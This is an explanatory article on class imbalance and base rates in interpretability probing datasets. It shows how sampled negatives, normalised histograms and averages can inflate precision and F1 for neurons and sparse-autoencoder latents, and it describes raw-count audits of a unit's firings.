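# Base rates and class imbalance in probing datasets: how sampled negatives and averages hide rare features

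## What is a probing dataset, and what do its scores measure?

A probing dataset is a collection of inputs to a neural network, each labeled by whether it has some property, such as being a verb or being written in French. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute internally, use these datasets to test whether a particular part of a network tracks the property. They run the inputs through the network, record the numbers that part produces, and score how closely those numbers follow the labels.

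The scores depend on the make-up of the dataset as well as on the network. Most properties are rare in ordinary text, so a dataset that mirrored it would contain few inputs with a given property. Researchers therefore build datasets in which the property is far more common. A property's base rate, or prevalence, is the share of inputs that have it. A dataset is imbalanced when one class far outnumbers the other. A score measured at one base rate can be a poor guide to how the same part of the network behaves at another.

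### Activations, units and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Layer by layer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A neuron is a single position in one of these lists. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" only for positions just after a layer's nonlinear step, a function applied to each number separately. This separate treatment makes a single position there more likely to mean something than an arbitrary mixture of positions. A neuron fires on an input when its activation exceeds a stated threshold.

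A feature is a property of the input that most people could recognise, such as "this token is a verb". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that neurons that fire for exactly one feature seem rare in large language models. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons because the features share neurons in overlapping combinations. Sharing neurons causes interference between features, but there is little interference when each feature is rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Superposition results in polysemantic neurons, which fire for several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

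Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $\mathbf{d}_i$:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and each weight $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero or positive. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the weights, so most of them are zero on any given input. A latent is a learned direction together with its weight. Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 latents from a layer of 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely.

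They call these latents "features", as many papers do. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) instead uses "feature" for the concept and "latent" for the learned direction that may or may not encode it. This usage is safer when working with probing datasets, because they are used to test whether a latent matches a feature. The broader term "unit" covers both neurons and latents. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define it broadly enough to include any single number that a network computes from its input.

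A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from activations. It usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the probe to a handful of neurons, sometimes just one. Their simplest method for choosing a single neuron subtracts each neuron's average activation on inputs without the feature from its average on inputs with it, then picks the neuron with the largest difference. They set that neuron's weight and cut-off with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and score the probe on inputs held back from training. They ran this kind of search for more than 100 features in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Each search produces a candidate neuron that may represent the feature.

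### Why positives come first

A probing dataset contains inputs with the feature, called positives, and inputs without it, called negatives. One could collect both by drawing tokens at random from a large body of text, the corpus, and labelling each one, but for a rare feature almost all of the labelling would go into negatives. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, lists one that it describes as firing on Arabic text, with an activation density of 0.007%, or about one token in 14,000. A random sample would need some 14 million tokens to include a thousand on which this latent fires.

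This case does not seem unusual, though no one can be sure without knowing the full list of features in a real model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data meant to resemble a language model's activations, with 16,384 features of very unequal frequency. An average input contains about 34 of them, so the mean base rate is roughly 0.2%. They chose this rate rather than measuring it in a real model, but it gives an idea of what specialists consider realistic.

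Labels also cost money. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that asking crowd workers to label every input will probably give noisy results, since most inputs lack the concept. Using a language model instead only partly solves the problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used one to judge whether features were present in texts, but labelled only 1,000 of 5,000 texts because of the expense.

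Researchers usually begin with places where positives are easy to find. Gurnee and colleagues used existing document labels to identify the language of parliamentary proceedings, found mathematical notation in scientific papers by pattern matching, and looked up politicians and athletes in Wikidata, a public database. They then sampled negatives. For two-word phrases such as "social security", they gathered 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different first word. The base rate in that dataset is 20%, far higher than the share of English text that any such phrase makes up. Across all their datasets, the share of positives ranges from 11% to 50%.

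The negatives in a dataset like this are sampled negatives, a small draw from a very large pool, which the dataset therefore heavily under-represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this problem because their generated data, unlike real text, comes with a record of which features are present in every input. They can therefore draw inputs at the features' natural frequencies and score all of them.

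### The four-cell table

Suppose a dataset holds 20 tokens, 5 of which are French words. A unit fires on 4 of the French words and on 2 of the other tokens. Each token falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is a French word and whether the unit fires on it.

| | Token is French | Token is not French |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 4 true positives (TP) | 2 false positives (FP) |
| Unit does not fire | 1 false negative (FN) | 13 true negatives (TN) |

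The meanings of "true" and "false" depend on which side is treated as the prediction and which as the fact. From here on, the unit is the predictor and the feature label is the truth. Gurnee and colleagues use this convention, as do Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who score each latent as a classifier for the feature it matches best.

Precision is the share of firings that have the feature, and recall is the share of feature inputs on which the unit fires:

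$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.80$$

F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of its two ingredients:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} = \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.73$$

People prefer F1 to an ordinary average of precision and recall because the average can be fairly high even for a unit that fires on every token. If a unit fired on all 20 tokens, its recall would be perfect and its precision would equal the base rate, 5/20 or 0.25. The ordinary average of the two is 0.63, whereas F1 is 0.40.

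Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the prediction matches the label, here 17/20 or 0.85. A unit that never fired would still reach 0.75, because 15 of the 20 tokens are negatives. True negatives do not affect precision, recall or F1, and Gurnee and colleagues chose F1 as their main score because they care more about the positive class than the negative one.

Coverage is the share of a unit's firings in the whole corpus that the feature accounts for. It has the same formula as precision, and the two are equal when the dataset has the same base rate as the corpus and its negatives are a fair sample of the corpus's negatives. They can differ widely in a dataset with sampled negatives.

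All of these numbers depend on the threshold above which an activation counts as a firing. For latents, zero is a natural choice, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it. Many neurons have small positive and negative activations, so zero means little for them. A one-neuron probe learns its threshold from the labels, while Oikarinen and colleagues count a top fraction of activations, such as the highest 5%. Raising the threshold removes firings, so recall falls or stays the same, and precision often rises. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and recall.

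### When the explanation is the predictor

Other papers start from the unit and test a text explanation of it. This reverses the roles, so the explanation predicts where the unit will fire and the unit's actual firing is the truth. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) do this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. If the explanation is "years between 2000 and 2003" and the neuron doesn't fire on "2001", they count a Type I error, because the explanation falsely predicted firing. If the neuron fires on "pizza", they count a Type II error. If the unit were the predictor instead, the silence on "2001" would be a false negative and the firing on "pizza" would be a false positive.

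Their precision therefore divides by the number of inputs that fit the explanation, and their recall divides by the number of firings. They tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, all of which had scored highly in an earlier automated test. They report an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. In the convention adopted above, those are a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. The neurons fired on about two thirds of the inputs that fit their explanations, and about half of the firings in the test set were on inputs that fit. Recall in an explanation paper is the same as coverage if the test set contains every firing in a corpus, or a fair sample of them.

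Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example that makes the swap easy to check. A hypothetical neuron is tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the first three, so the right description is "pet". They score four candidate descriptions, treating each description as the predictor. The table below converts their figures to treat the neuron as the predictor, and the F1 values follow from the same counts.

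| Proposed feature | Precision (their recall) | Recall (their precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the explanation is "dog", the neuron's firings on both dogs are true positives under either convention. Its firing on the cat is a false positive when the neuron is the predictor, but a false negative when the explanation is the predictor, because "dog" doesn't predict that firing. Reversing the roles always swaps false positives with false negatives and leaves true positives and true negatives unchanged, so precision and recall swap too. F1 stays the same because its formula adds false positives and false negatives together.

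The same paper also notes that papers on explanations use these names inconsistently, and that some earlier work followed the classifier's convention, which reverses them. To tell what a paper means by "precision", a reader can check the denominator. If it counts firings, the number is precision in the sense used here, whatever the paper calls it.

### What low precision and low recall suggest

The pets example also shows how to interpret an imperfect score. "Dog" is too narrow a description of the neuron, so precision is low even though recall is high. "Animal" is too broad, so recall drops while precision stays perfect.

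Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they studied. Searching for passive verbs, they found a neuron in layer 8 with high recall and low precision. It fired on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun. Searching for verbs in general, they found a neuron in layer 9 with the opposite pattern. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other grammatical types. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category. The researchers take this as a warning against assuming that a model divides language up as people do, which seems right, so a neuron is "broader" or "narrower" only relative to the label being tested.

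Another common cause of low precision is that the unit represents several unrelated things, including the feature. Gurnee and colleagues contrast a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons, which share a broader meaning, with one that fires for dice and poetry, which are unrelated. The first neuron could have the same middling precision on a "knife" dataset as the second has on a "dice" dataset, so someone has to look at the false positives to tell the two cases apart. The neurons found in the search for two-word phrases were polysemantic, and all of them had higher recall than precision.

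Low recall can also have more than one explanation. The unit may represent a narrower concept, as the layer 9 neuron seems to. A latent can also have low recall because of feature absorption, where a latent for a general feature doesn't fire on certain cases because more specific latents fire on them instead. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with a latent for "starts with S" that fires on seven cases out of ten while other latents cover the remaining three. Its recall is 70%, but it still represents the general concept with some cases missing, rather than a natural narrower one.

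A feature may also be spread over several units, none of which matches it well alone. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used F1 scores to match latents to human labels on bird photographs, and found that groups of latents captured the labelled attributes better than single latents did. A poor score for the best single unit is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

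High precision calls for more caution than low precision, because the dataset may leave out inputs that would cause false positives. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for tokens in scientific paper titles, even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations.

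## How can a neuron reach F1 above 0.95 when the feature explains under half of its activations?

Gurnee and colleagues found the paper-title neuron while probing for features of LaTeX, the markup language used for most papers on the public archive arXiv. They took the first 1,024 tokens of 4,486 arXiv papers, about 4.6 million tokens. Their positives were a random sample of the tokens inside titles. They say that a researcher with no specific idea of what else the neuron might respond to will probably choose negatives at random from the tokens outside titles. Positives made up about 26% of their LaTeX datasets.

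The neuron's F1 for paper titles was above 0.95, but raw counts showed that paper titles accounted for under half of its activations. On inspection, the rest were for section titles. The study's figure includes a panel of raw counts, but the text gives neither the counts nor the precision and recall behind the F1 score.

One neuron might respond to both paper titles and section titles because, in LaTeX, both are short headings in braces after a command: `\title{...}` for the paper and `\section{...}` for a section. Only paper titles are labeled as positives, so every firing on a section title is a false positive. But a random sample of tokens outside paper titles contains very few section titles.

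Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this combination of uneven sampling and rare features is perhaps the most common way that imbalances in a dataset distort precision and recall, especially in datasets that researchers build from scratch. They don't estimate how often it happens.

### A constructed example

The paper gives no counts, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 tokens, including 1,000 in paper titles and 1,100 in section titles. A neuron fires on 960 of the paper-title tokens, all 1,100 section-title tokens and 100 other tokens scattered through the text. Paper titles account for 960 of its 2,160 firings, or 44%.

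A researcher now builds a probing dataset from the same corpus, using all 1,000 paper-title tokens and 3,000 random negatives. The base rate is 25%, close to that of the real LaTeX datasets. The neuron fires on 1,200 of the corpus's 999,000 negatives, or about one in 830, so the researcher should expect 3.6 false positives among the 3,000 sampled.

| | Whole corpus | Probing dataset |
|---|---|---|
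| Paper-title tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other tokens | 999,000 | 3,000 |
| True positives | 960 | 960 |
| False negatives | 40 | 40 |
| False positives | 1,200 | 3.6 (expected) |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.996 |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

The neuron is the same in both columns. The researcher kept every positive but only one negative in 333, which removed nearly all the false positives. The F1 of 0.98 is correct for the sampled dataset and is misleading only if someone takes it to describe what the neuron does in ordinary text.

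### Precision and F1 at any base rate

The same calculation works for any unit. Let $p$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of negatives on which the unit fires. A dataset of $N$ inputs has $pN$ positives and $(1-p)N$ negatives, so the counts are:

$$TP = prN \qquad FN = p(1-r)N \qquad FP = (1-p)fN$$

Putting these into the definitions of precision and F1, and cancelling $N$, gives:

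$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} = \frac{2pr}{pr+p+(1-p)f}$$

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for F1. *Evaluation* (2020) makes the more general point that recall, the false-positive rate and the ratio of the two classes determine every ratio computed from the four-cell table.

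Recall depends only on the positives, and the false-positive rate only on the negatives. Neither should change, apart from chance, when a researcher keeps a random part of one class. Precision does change, because it compares a count from one class with a count from the other. Siblini (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, illustrates this by removing a random half of the positives, which lowers precision but leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged. Sampling the negatives raises precision, and the effect is far stronger in the constructed example because the researcher keeps only one in 333 negatives, whereas Siblini keeps half the positives.

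The next table keeps the example's recall of 0.96 and false-positive rate of 0.12% fixed and varies only the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.996 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

F1 hardly changes as the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, then drops sharply. When positives are common, the term $(1-p)f$ is tiny compared with the others, so F1 stays near $2r/(1+r)$, a ceiling that depends only on recall. The base rates of Gurnee and colleagues' datasets range from 11% to 50%, all in the part of this table where F1 is nearly flat. A researcher who tried several base rates within that range would get nearly the same score each time and might wrongly conclude that the base rate didn't matter.

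Precision falls below one half when false positives outnumber true positives, which happens when $(1-p)f$ is greater than $pr$. For this neuron, that means a base rate below about one token in 800. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a similar example, in which a classifier finds every positive and wrongly flags 1% of negatives. If there is one positive for every hundred negatives, half of its detections are false alarms, so even a false-positive rate this low can be too high for a rare feature.

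On a dataset like this one, a unit can also have an F1 above 0.95 when the feature explains far less than 44% of its activations. At a base rate of 25%, a unit with perfect recall can fire on 3.5% of negatives and still have an F1 of 0.95. In the million-token corpus, that unit would fire on about 35,000 non-title tokens, and paper titles would make up less than 3% of its firings.

Training a single-neuron probe on more negatives can only move its cut-off, because the neuron's activations already fix how it ranks the inputs. Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes with balanced class weights, which make the two classes count equally in total however many examples each has, so the resulting cut-off suits a base rate of 50%. A higher cut-off would remove some false positives, but it would remove true positives at the same rate if the neuron fires as strongly on section titles as on paper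 titles.

F1 can drop even when the false-positive rate falls. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues that this happens in a setting where both recall and the false-positive rate fall as positives become rarer.

### Why a histogram hides the same firings

Researchers often check a score by plotting the unit's activations as two histograms, one for inputs with the feature and one for inputs without it. If the classes differ greatly in size, they can normalise each histogram by dividing the height of every bar by the number of inputs in its class, so that the bars add up to 100%. This makes the shapes easy to compare, but the plot no longer shows how many inputs each bar represents.

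In the constructed example, 96% of the title histogram lies above the firing threshold, compared with only 0.12% of the non-title histogram, because section titles are about 0.1% of the negatives and the neuron fires on almost no other negatives. On a plot where 100% is 10 centimetres high, a bar containing every section title would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. In practice the section titles would probably spread over several even lower bars, and the reader would see two cleanly separated humps.

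A histogram of raw counts from the whole corpus would show the neuron firing on 1,100 section-title tokens and 960 paper-title tokens. Normalising reverses their order because the corpus has 999 non-title tokens for every paper-title token, so the non-title bars, which include the section titles, shrink 999 times as much. A logarithmic scale would make the normalised section-title bar visible, but it would still look much shorter than the paper-title bar, even though it represents more tokens. The raw counts have to come from natural text, because in the probing dataset the neuron fires on 960 paper-title tokens and only about four others.

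Averages have the same weakness, which affects both the search for a neuron and the checks afterwards. The simplest search compares average activations on positives and negatives. Suppose the example's neuron has an activation of 5 when it fires and 0 otherwise. Its average is 4.8 on paper titles and 0.006 on everything else, a difference of 4.794. A second neuron that fired equally strongly on the same 960 paper-title tokens, and on nothing else, would have a difference of 4.800, so the search would rank it slightly higher. If the first neuron's activations were 1% stronger, it would rank first, even though most of its firings have nothing to do with paper titles.

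In discussing a neuron that seems to respond to French, Gurnee and colleagues warn that random samples and summary statistics will probably miss sufficiently rare features, even when a researcher computes the statistics separately for each token in the vocabulary. For example, the word "results" appears in many section titles but far more often in running text, so a neuron that fires on it only in headings would have a low average activation for that word.

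### Separating the base rate from the rare subgroup

The probing dataset in the constructed example has two separate problems. Its base rate differs from the corpus's, and it contains only about three tokens from the one subgroup of negatives that the neuron activates on as it does on paper titles.

The change in base rate is enough by itself to raise F1 from 0.61 to 0.98. Every count in the first table and every score would be the same if the neuron's 1,200 false positives were scattered over unrelated tokens, but the neuron would then be a noisy detector of paper titles rather than the good detector of headings it is in this example. If the researcher relabels the corpus so that both paper titles and section titles are positives, the neuron's precision on the whole corpus rises to 0.95, its recall to 0.98 and its F1 to 0.97. The neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' paper also fits the description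 of a heading detector, since the activations that paper titles didn't explain were for section titles.

The subgroup matters because a false-positive rate is an average over all the negatives. The example's neuron fires on every section title but on only 0.01% of the other negatives. Section titles are so scarce that the average is only 0.12%. A different mix of negatives would change the average, and therefore precision and F1, even if the base rate stayed the same.

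| Negatives | Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 999,000 in the corpus | 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| All except section titles | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 3,000 at random | 25% | 0.996 | 0.98 |
| 1,100 section titles and 1,900 others at random | 25% | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The second row shows that matching the corpus's base rate isn't enough if the negatives leave out the subgroup. In the fourth row, F1 is low despite the high base rate because the dataset includes every section title. But to build that dataset, the researcher would already have to suspect section titles.

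The base rate is easier to correct. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that the share of positives in a test set may differ from the share in the application of interest. A researcher can estimate recall and the false-positive rate on the probing dataset, then calculate precision using the corpus's base rate. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) similarly recommends plotting precision against recall using the proportion of positives expected in the target population. With the expected 3.6 false positives among 3,000 random negatives, this correction would give a precision of 0.44, the true value for the corpus.

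The figure of 3.6 false positives is an average, and the count would vary between samples. About 94% of random samples of this size would contain between one and seven false positives, and the corrected precision would range from 0.74 with one to 0.29 with seven. About one sample in 37 would contain none, which would make the corrected precision 1.00. The uncorrected F1 rounds to 0.98 in all of these cases, so it does not reflect this uncertainty. The formula corrects for the base rate, but a few thousand random negatives are too few to measure such a small false-positive rate well.

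The correction also fails if the negatives exclude the relevant subgroup by design. In Gurnee and colleagues' datasets for two-word phrases, for example, every negative shares a word with the phrase. Many neurons separated the phrase from these negatives almost perfectly, but fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a much wider body of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". A dataset for "prime factors" whose negatives all contain "prime" or "factors" has no examples like "International Coven", so its false-positive rate doesn't measure how often the neuron fires on such phrases, whatever base rate goes into the formula.

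Sparse-autoencoder latents can show similar mismatches. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) identified the latent that best predicted the labels in each of many datasets, then had GPT-4o describe it. For a dataset about whether a headline dated from the Obama administration, the best latent had an AUC of 0.782, but its description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". AUC is the probability that the latent is more active on a random positive than on a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

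The base rate can't explain that mismatch, because AUC doesn't depend on it. Numbers may have been more common in headlines from those years, in which case the latent could score fairly well without representing anything about Obama. But the description may also be wrong. The same paper reports an AUC of 0.989 on a dataset about Italy for a latent that GPT-4o described as firing on the names of researchers and scientific authors. According to the paper, that latent does fire on Italian concepts, as its score suggests. Either a score or a description could be wrong, so a mismatch between them is a reason to look at what the latent fires on.

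## What does counting raw activations reveal, and what can it miss?

The most direct way to learn what a unit fires on is to run it over ordinary text and count. A raw-count audit does this for one proposed feature. It estimates the unit's coverage, the share of its firings that the feature accounts for, in five steps:

1. Run the network over a natural corpus, such as a large mix of web pages, books and code.
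2. Fix a firing threshold and record every token on which the unit exceeds it.
3. Draw a random sample of these firings and label each one for the feature, without seeing how strongly the unit fired.
4. Report the share that have the feature, with a confidence interval.
5. Sort the unexplained firings into groups, name the groups and report the share of each.

In the constructed million-token corpus, paper titles accounted for 44% of the neuron's firings. A random sample of 300 firings would contain about 133 paper-title tokens, 153 section-title tokens and 14 others. A researcher could notice the section titles without suspecting them beforehand, because they make up about half of this sample, whereas the 3,000 random negatives included only about three section-title tokens.

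The audit takes little work because the network computes the unit's activation on every token anyway, and only the firings need labels. One pass over the corpus can also cover many units. Some features don't need hand labelling. Gurnee and colleagues marked most of their LaTeX features with regular expressions, which are searchable text patterns. A rule like that can label every firing, but they still had to inspect the firings that didn't match to recognise them as section titles.

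### How many firings to label

Suppose a researcher labels $n$ random firings and a share $q$ of them have the feature. The 95% confidence interval for coverage is roughly:

$$q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With 300 labels and a share of 0.44, the margin is about 0.06 and the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.50. With 100 labels the margin would be 0.10, too wide to tell whether the feature explains more or less than half of the firings. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. Corpus size hardly matters, since 300 labels give nearly the same margin whether the unit fired ten thousand times or ten million.

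This formula breaks down when every sampled firing has the feature, because the margin becomes zero. If exceptions make up a share $e$ of all firings, a random sample of $n$ contains none of them with probability $(1-e)^n$. That probability falls to 5% when:

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A researcher who finds no exceptions among $n$ sampled firings can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about $3/n$ of all firings. For 300 firings, the bound is 1%. If the unit fires a million times in the corpus, there could still be up to about 10,000 exceptions. A second feature responsible for one firing in a thousand would be absent from a sample of 300 about 74% of the time.

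Both calculations assume independent draws. Labelling ten firings in each of 30 documents also produces 300 labels, but they contain less information than 300 independent ones because firings in the same document tend to be alike.

The calculations also assume correct labels, which can be hard to get. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a neuron in an image classifier that seemed to respond to curves of a particular orientation. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. The neuron fired on many images that he hadn't classed as curves, but when the researchers visualised what had driven it, they found faint curves in many of them. After hundreds of images, he had also begun to see afterimages, which made it hard to tell a subtle curve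 from an illusion.

Some of the apparent exceptions were therefore labelling errors. But rechecking only the exceptions biases the proposed feature's coverage upwards, since any correction can only raise it. It is safer to recheck a sample of the explained firings too.

### Naming the unexplained firings

A neuron's leftover firings will often fall into several groups. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a manual comparison of 50 random neurons with 50 random latents. The neurons typically fired in multiple unrelated contexts and seemed much less interpretable than the latents.

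Clustering can suggest how to group the texts on which a unit fires strongly. The researcher clusters the network's activations on those texts and looks for a shared meaning within each cluster. Gurnee and colleagues point out that whether two clusters share a meaning is still a subjective judgement.

Another method is to average the unit's activation for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons they had found using the names of athletes. Most of these neurons responded to words about a particular sport in general, including its players' names. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which seems to respond to Canada. The original dataset contained only people's names, so it could not have revealed either pattern.

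When a researcher names a group of firings, the name is a new hypothesis based on those same firings. The researcher should therefore estimate the group's share of all firings on a fresh sample.

### Choices that change the answer

Coverage depends on the threshold. For example, one latent from a small language model responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. Arabic's share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Coverage figures of 81% and 98% would both be correct, but a reader couldn't compare them without knowing the thresholds.

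Some researchers set the threshold relative to the unit's maximum activation. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) reports the share of images that activate a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum. This restricts the count to strong activations, but a single unusually strong one raises the threshold and can lower the count.

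Including weak activations can change conclusions about a whole set of neurons. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the activations of neurons in vision models into ranges and finds a label for each range. About 85% of the neurons had unrelated labels in different ranges. But the ranges that covered nearly the whole dataset often had labels such as "black or blue or grey", which the labelling algorithm also produces for random activations. An unexplained weak activation may therefore be noise rather than evidence of a second feature.

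One response is to weight each firing by its strength. Weighted coverage is the total activation on firings where the feature is present, divided by the total activation on all firings. If the constructed neuron activated at 5 on paper titles and at 2.5 on everything else it fires on, paper titles would account for 44% of its firings but 62% of its total activation.

Cammarata and colleagues preferred a weighted measure for their curve neuron. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, mostly very weakly, so a plot of raw frequencies hardly shows the strong firings. When activations were weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers argue that weighting better reflects how much each part of the activation range influences the rest of the network. This is reasonable, but weighting by strength can also hide a common, weakly activating feature, so it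 makes sense to report the plain count as well. Cammarata had labelled a fixed number of images from each activation range, so the sample needs reweighting before it can describe the whole corpus.

The result also depends on whether the researcher counts tokens or documents. Suppose a unit fires on 500 tokens in one French document and on a single token in each of 500 English documents. French accounts for half of its firings but only one of the 501 documents where it fires. Counting tokens fits the definition of coverage used here, but a document count would show that all the French firings come from one document.

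Averaging activations over a passage loses even more detail. Gurnee and colleagues searched for language neurons this way, and note that such averages can't distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs. They then recorded activations on every token to rule out these narrower neurons.

### Top examples and single corpora

Many researchers skip the random sample and read only the ten or twenty inputs with the highest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They ran BERT, an early language model, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in a random set.

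The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in a set of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each corpus alone suggested a clear interpretation of the neuron, but none of the three interpretations held in the other corpora.

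Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were mostly real, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents one feature.

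Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the corpora, which differ so much that a simple classifier could tell their sentences apart with high accuracy. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that score highest along any direction are likely to be close to one another and share a topic. A few unusual sentences appeared in these top tens repeatedly. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted without them.

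Their third explanation is annotator error. The annotators disagreed on 38% of the random sets, and individual annotators found from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per direction. Anyone who groups unexplained firings runs the same risk. Mixing in unmarked random sets would show how often the labeller finds patterns in noise.

Sampling firings at random avoids the bias towards extremes, but the results still depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each corpus into five bands by activation and counted common words in each band. Within a single corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, but this held in all four corpora for only 1.9%. Some relationships do hold generally, but a researcher can't identify them from one corpus.

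These figures may not carry over to other units, because the "neurons" in that study are positions in BERT's final output rather than positions just after a nonlinear step. But strong and moderate activations can differ in other models too. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) report that neurons in a model of images and text sometimes behave in distinctly different ways at moderate and strong activations.

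### Features too rare for the corpus

An audit can count only what the corpus contains. If a feature occurs once in a billion tokens, a corpus of 300 million tokens has about a 74% chance of not containing it. In that case, labelling more firings from the same corpus would not reveal the feature.

Neuron 70M.L1.N111, which fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", can look different when run on more text. Gurnee and colleagues ran it on 300 million tokens and found that it fired on many unrelated phrases. In 10 billion tokens from a different part of the same collection, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples might think the neuron detects one German word stem and miss the other phrases it fires on.

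Their French neuron poses the opposite problem, because it seems to have only one meaning. Setting neurons like it to zero made the models worse at predicting text in the relevant context and barely affected their predictions on other text. This supports the main interpretation, but an average over all other text can hide a rare second feature. Gurnee and colleagues say such features may be the hardest thing to rule out, and recommend reading the top examples in parts of the data where little French is likely to appear.

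Setting aside the French documents makes it easier to find a second feature that activates the neuron. Suppose the neuron fires a million times in a corpus, and an unrelated feature causes 100 of those firings. A random sample of 300 firings has about a 3% chance of including any of them. If setting aside the French documents leaves 1,000 firings, including all 100, a random sample of 300 should include about 30 of them. Many of the others might be French names in English text, on which the neuron also fires. The proportions in this second sample don't describe the whole corpus.

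If an audit finds no second feature, a researcher can claim only that any such feature is rare in the text examined. Cammarata and colleagues likewise concluded that any secondary function of curve neurons "would need to be rare".

### Inputs on which the unit stays silent

Coverage counts only firings, so it gives no information about inputs that have the feature but don't make the unit fire. A neuron that fired on 96 of the 1,000 paper-title tokens and on 120 other tokens would have the same 44% coverage as the constructed neuron, but its recall would be under 10% rather than 96%.

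Real units have such gaps. Many of the programming-language neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found don't fire inside code comments. The Arabic latent didn't fire on five sampled examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), but a different Arabic latent did.

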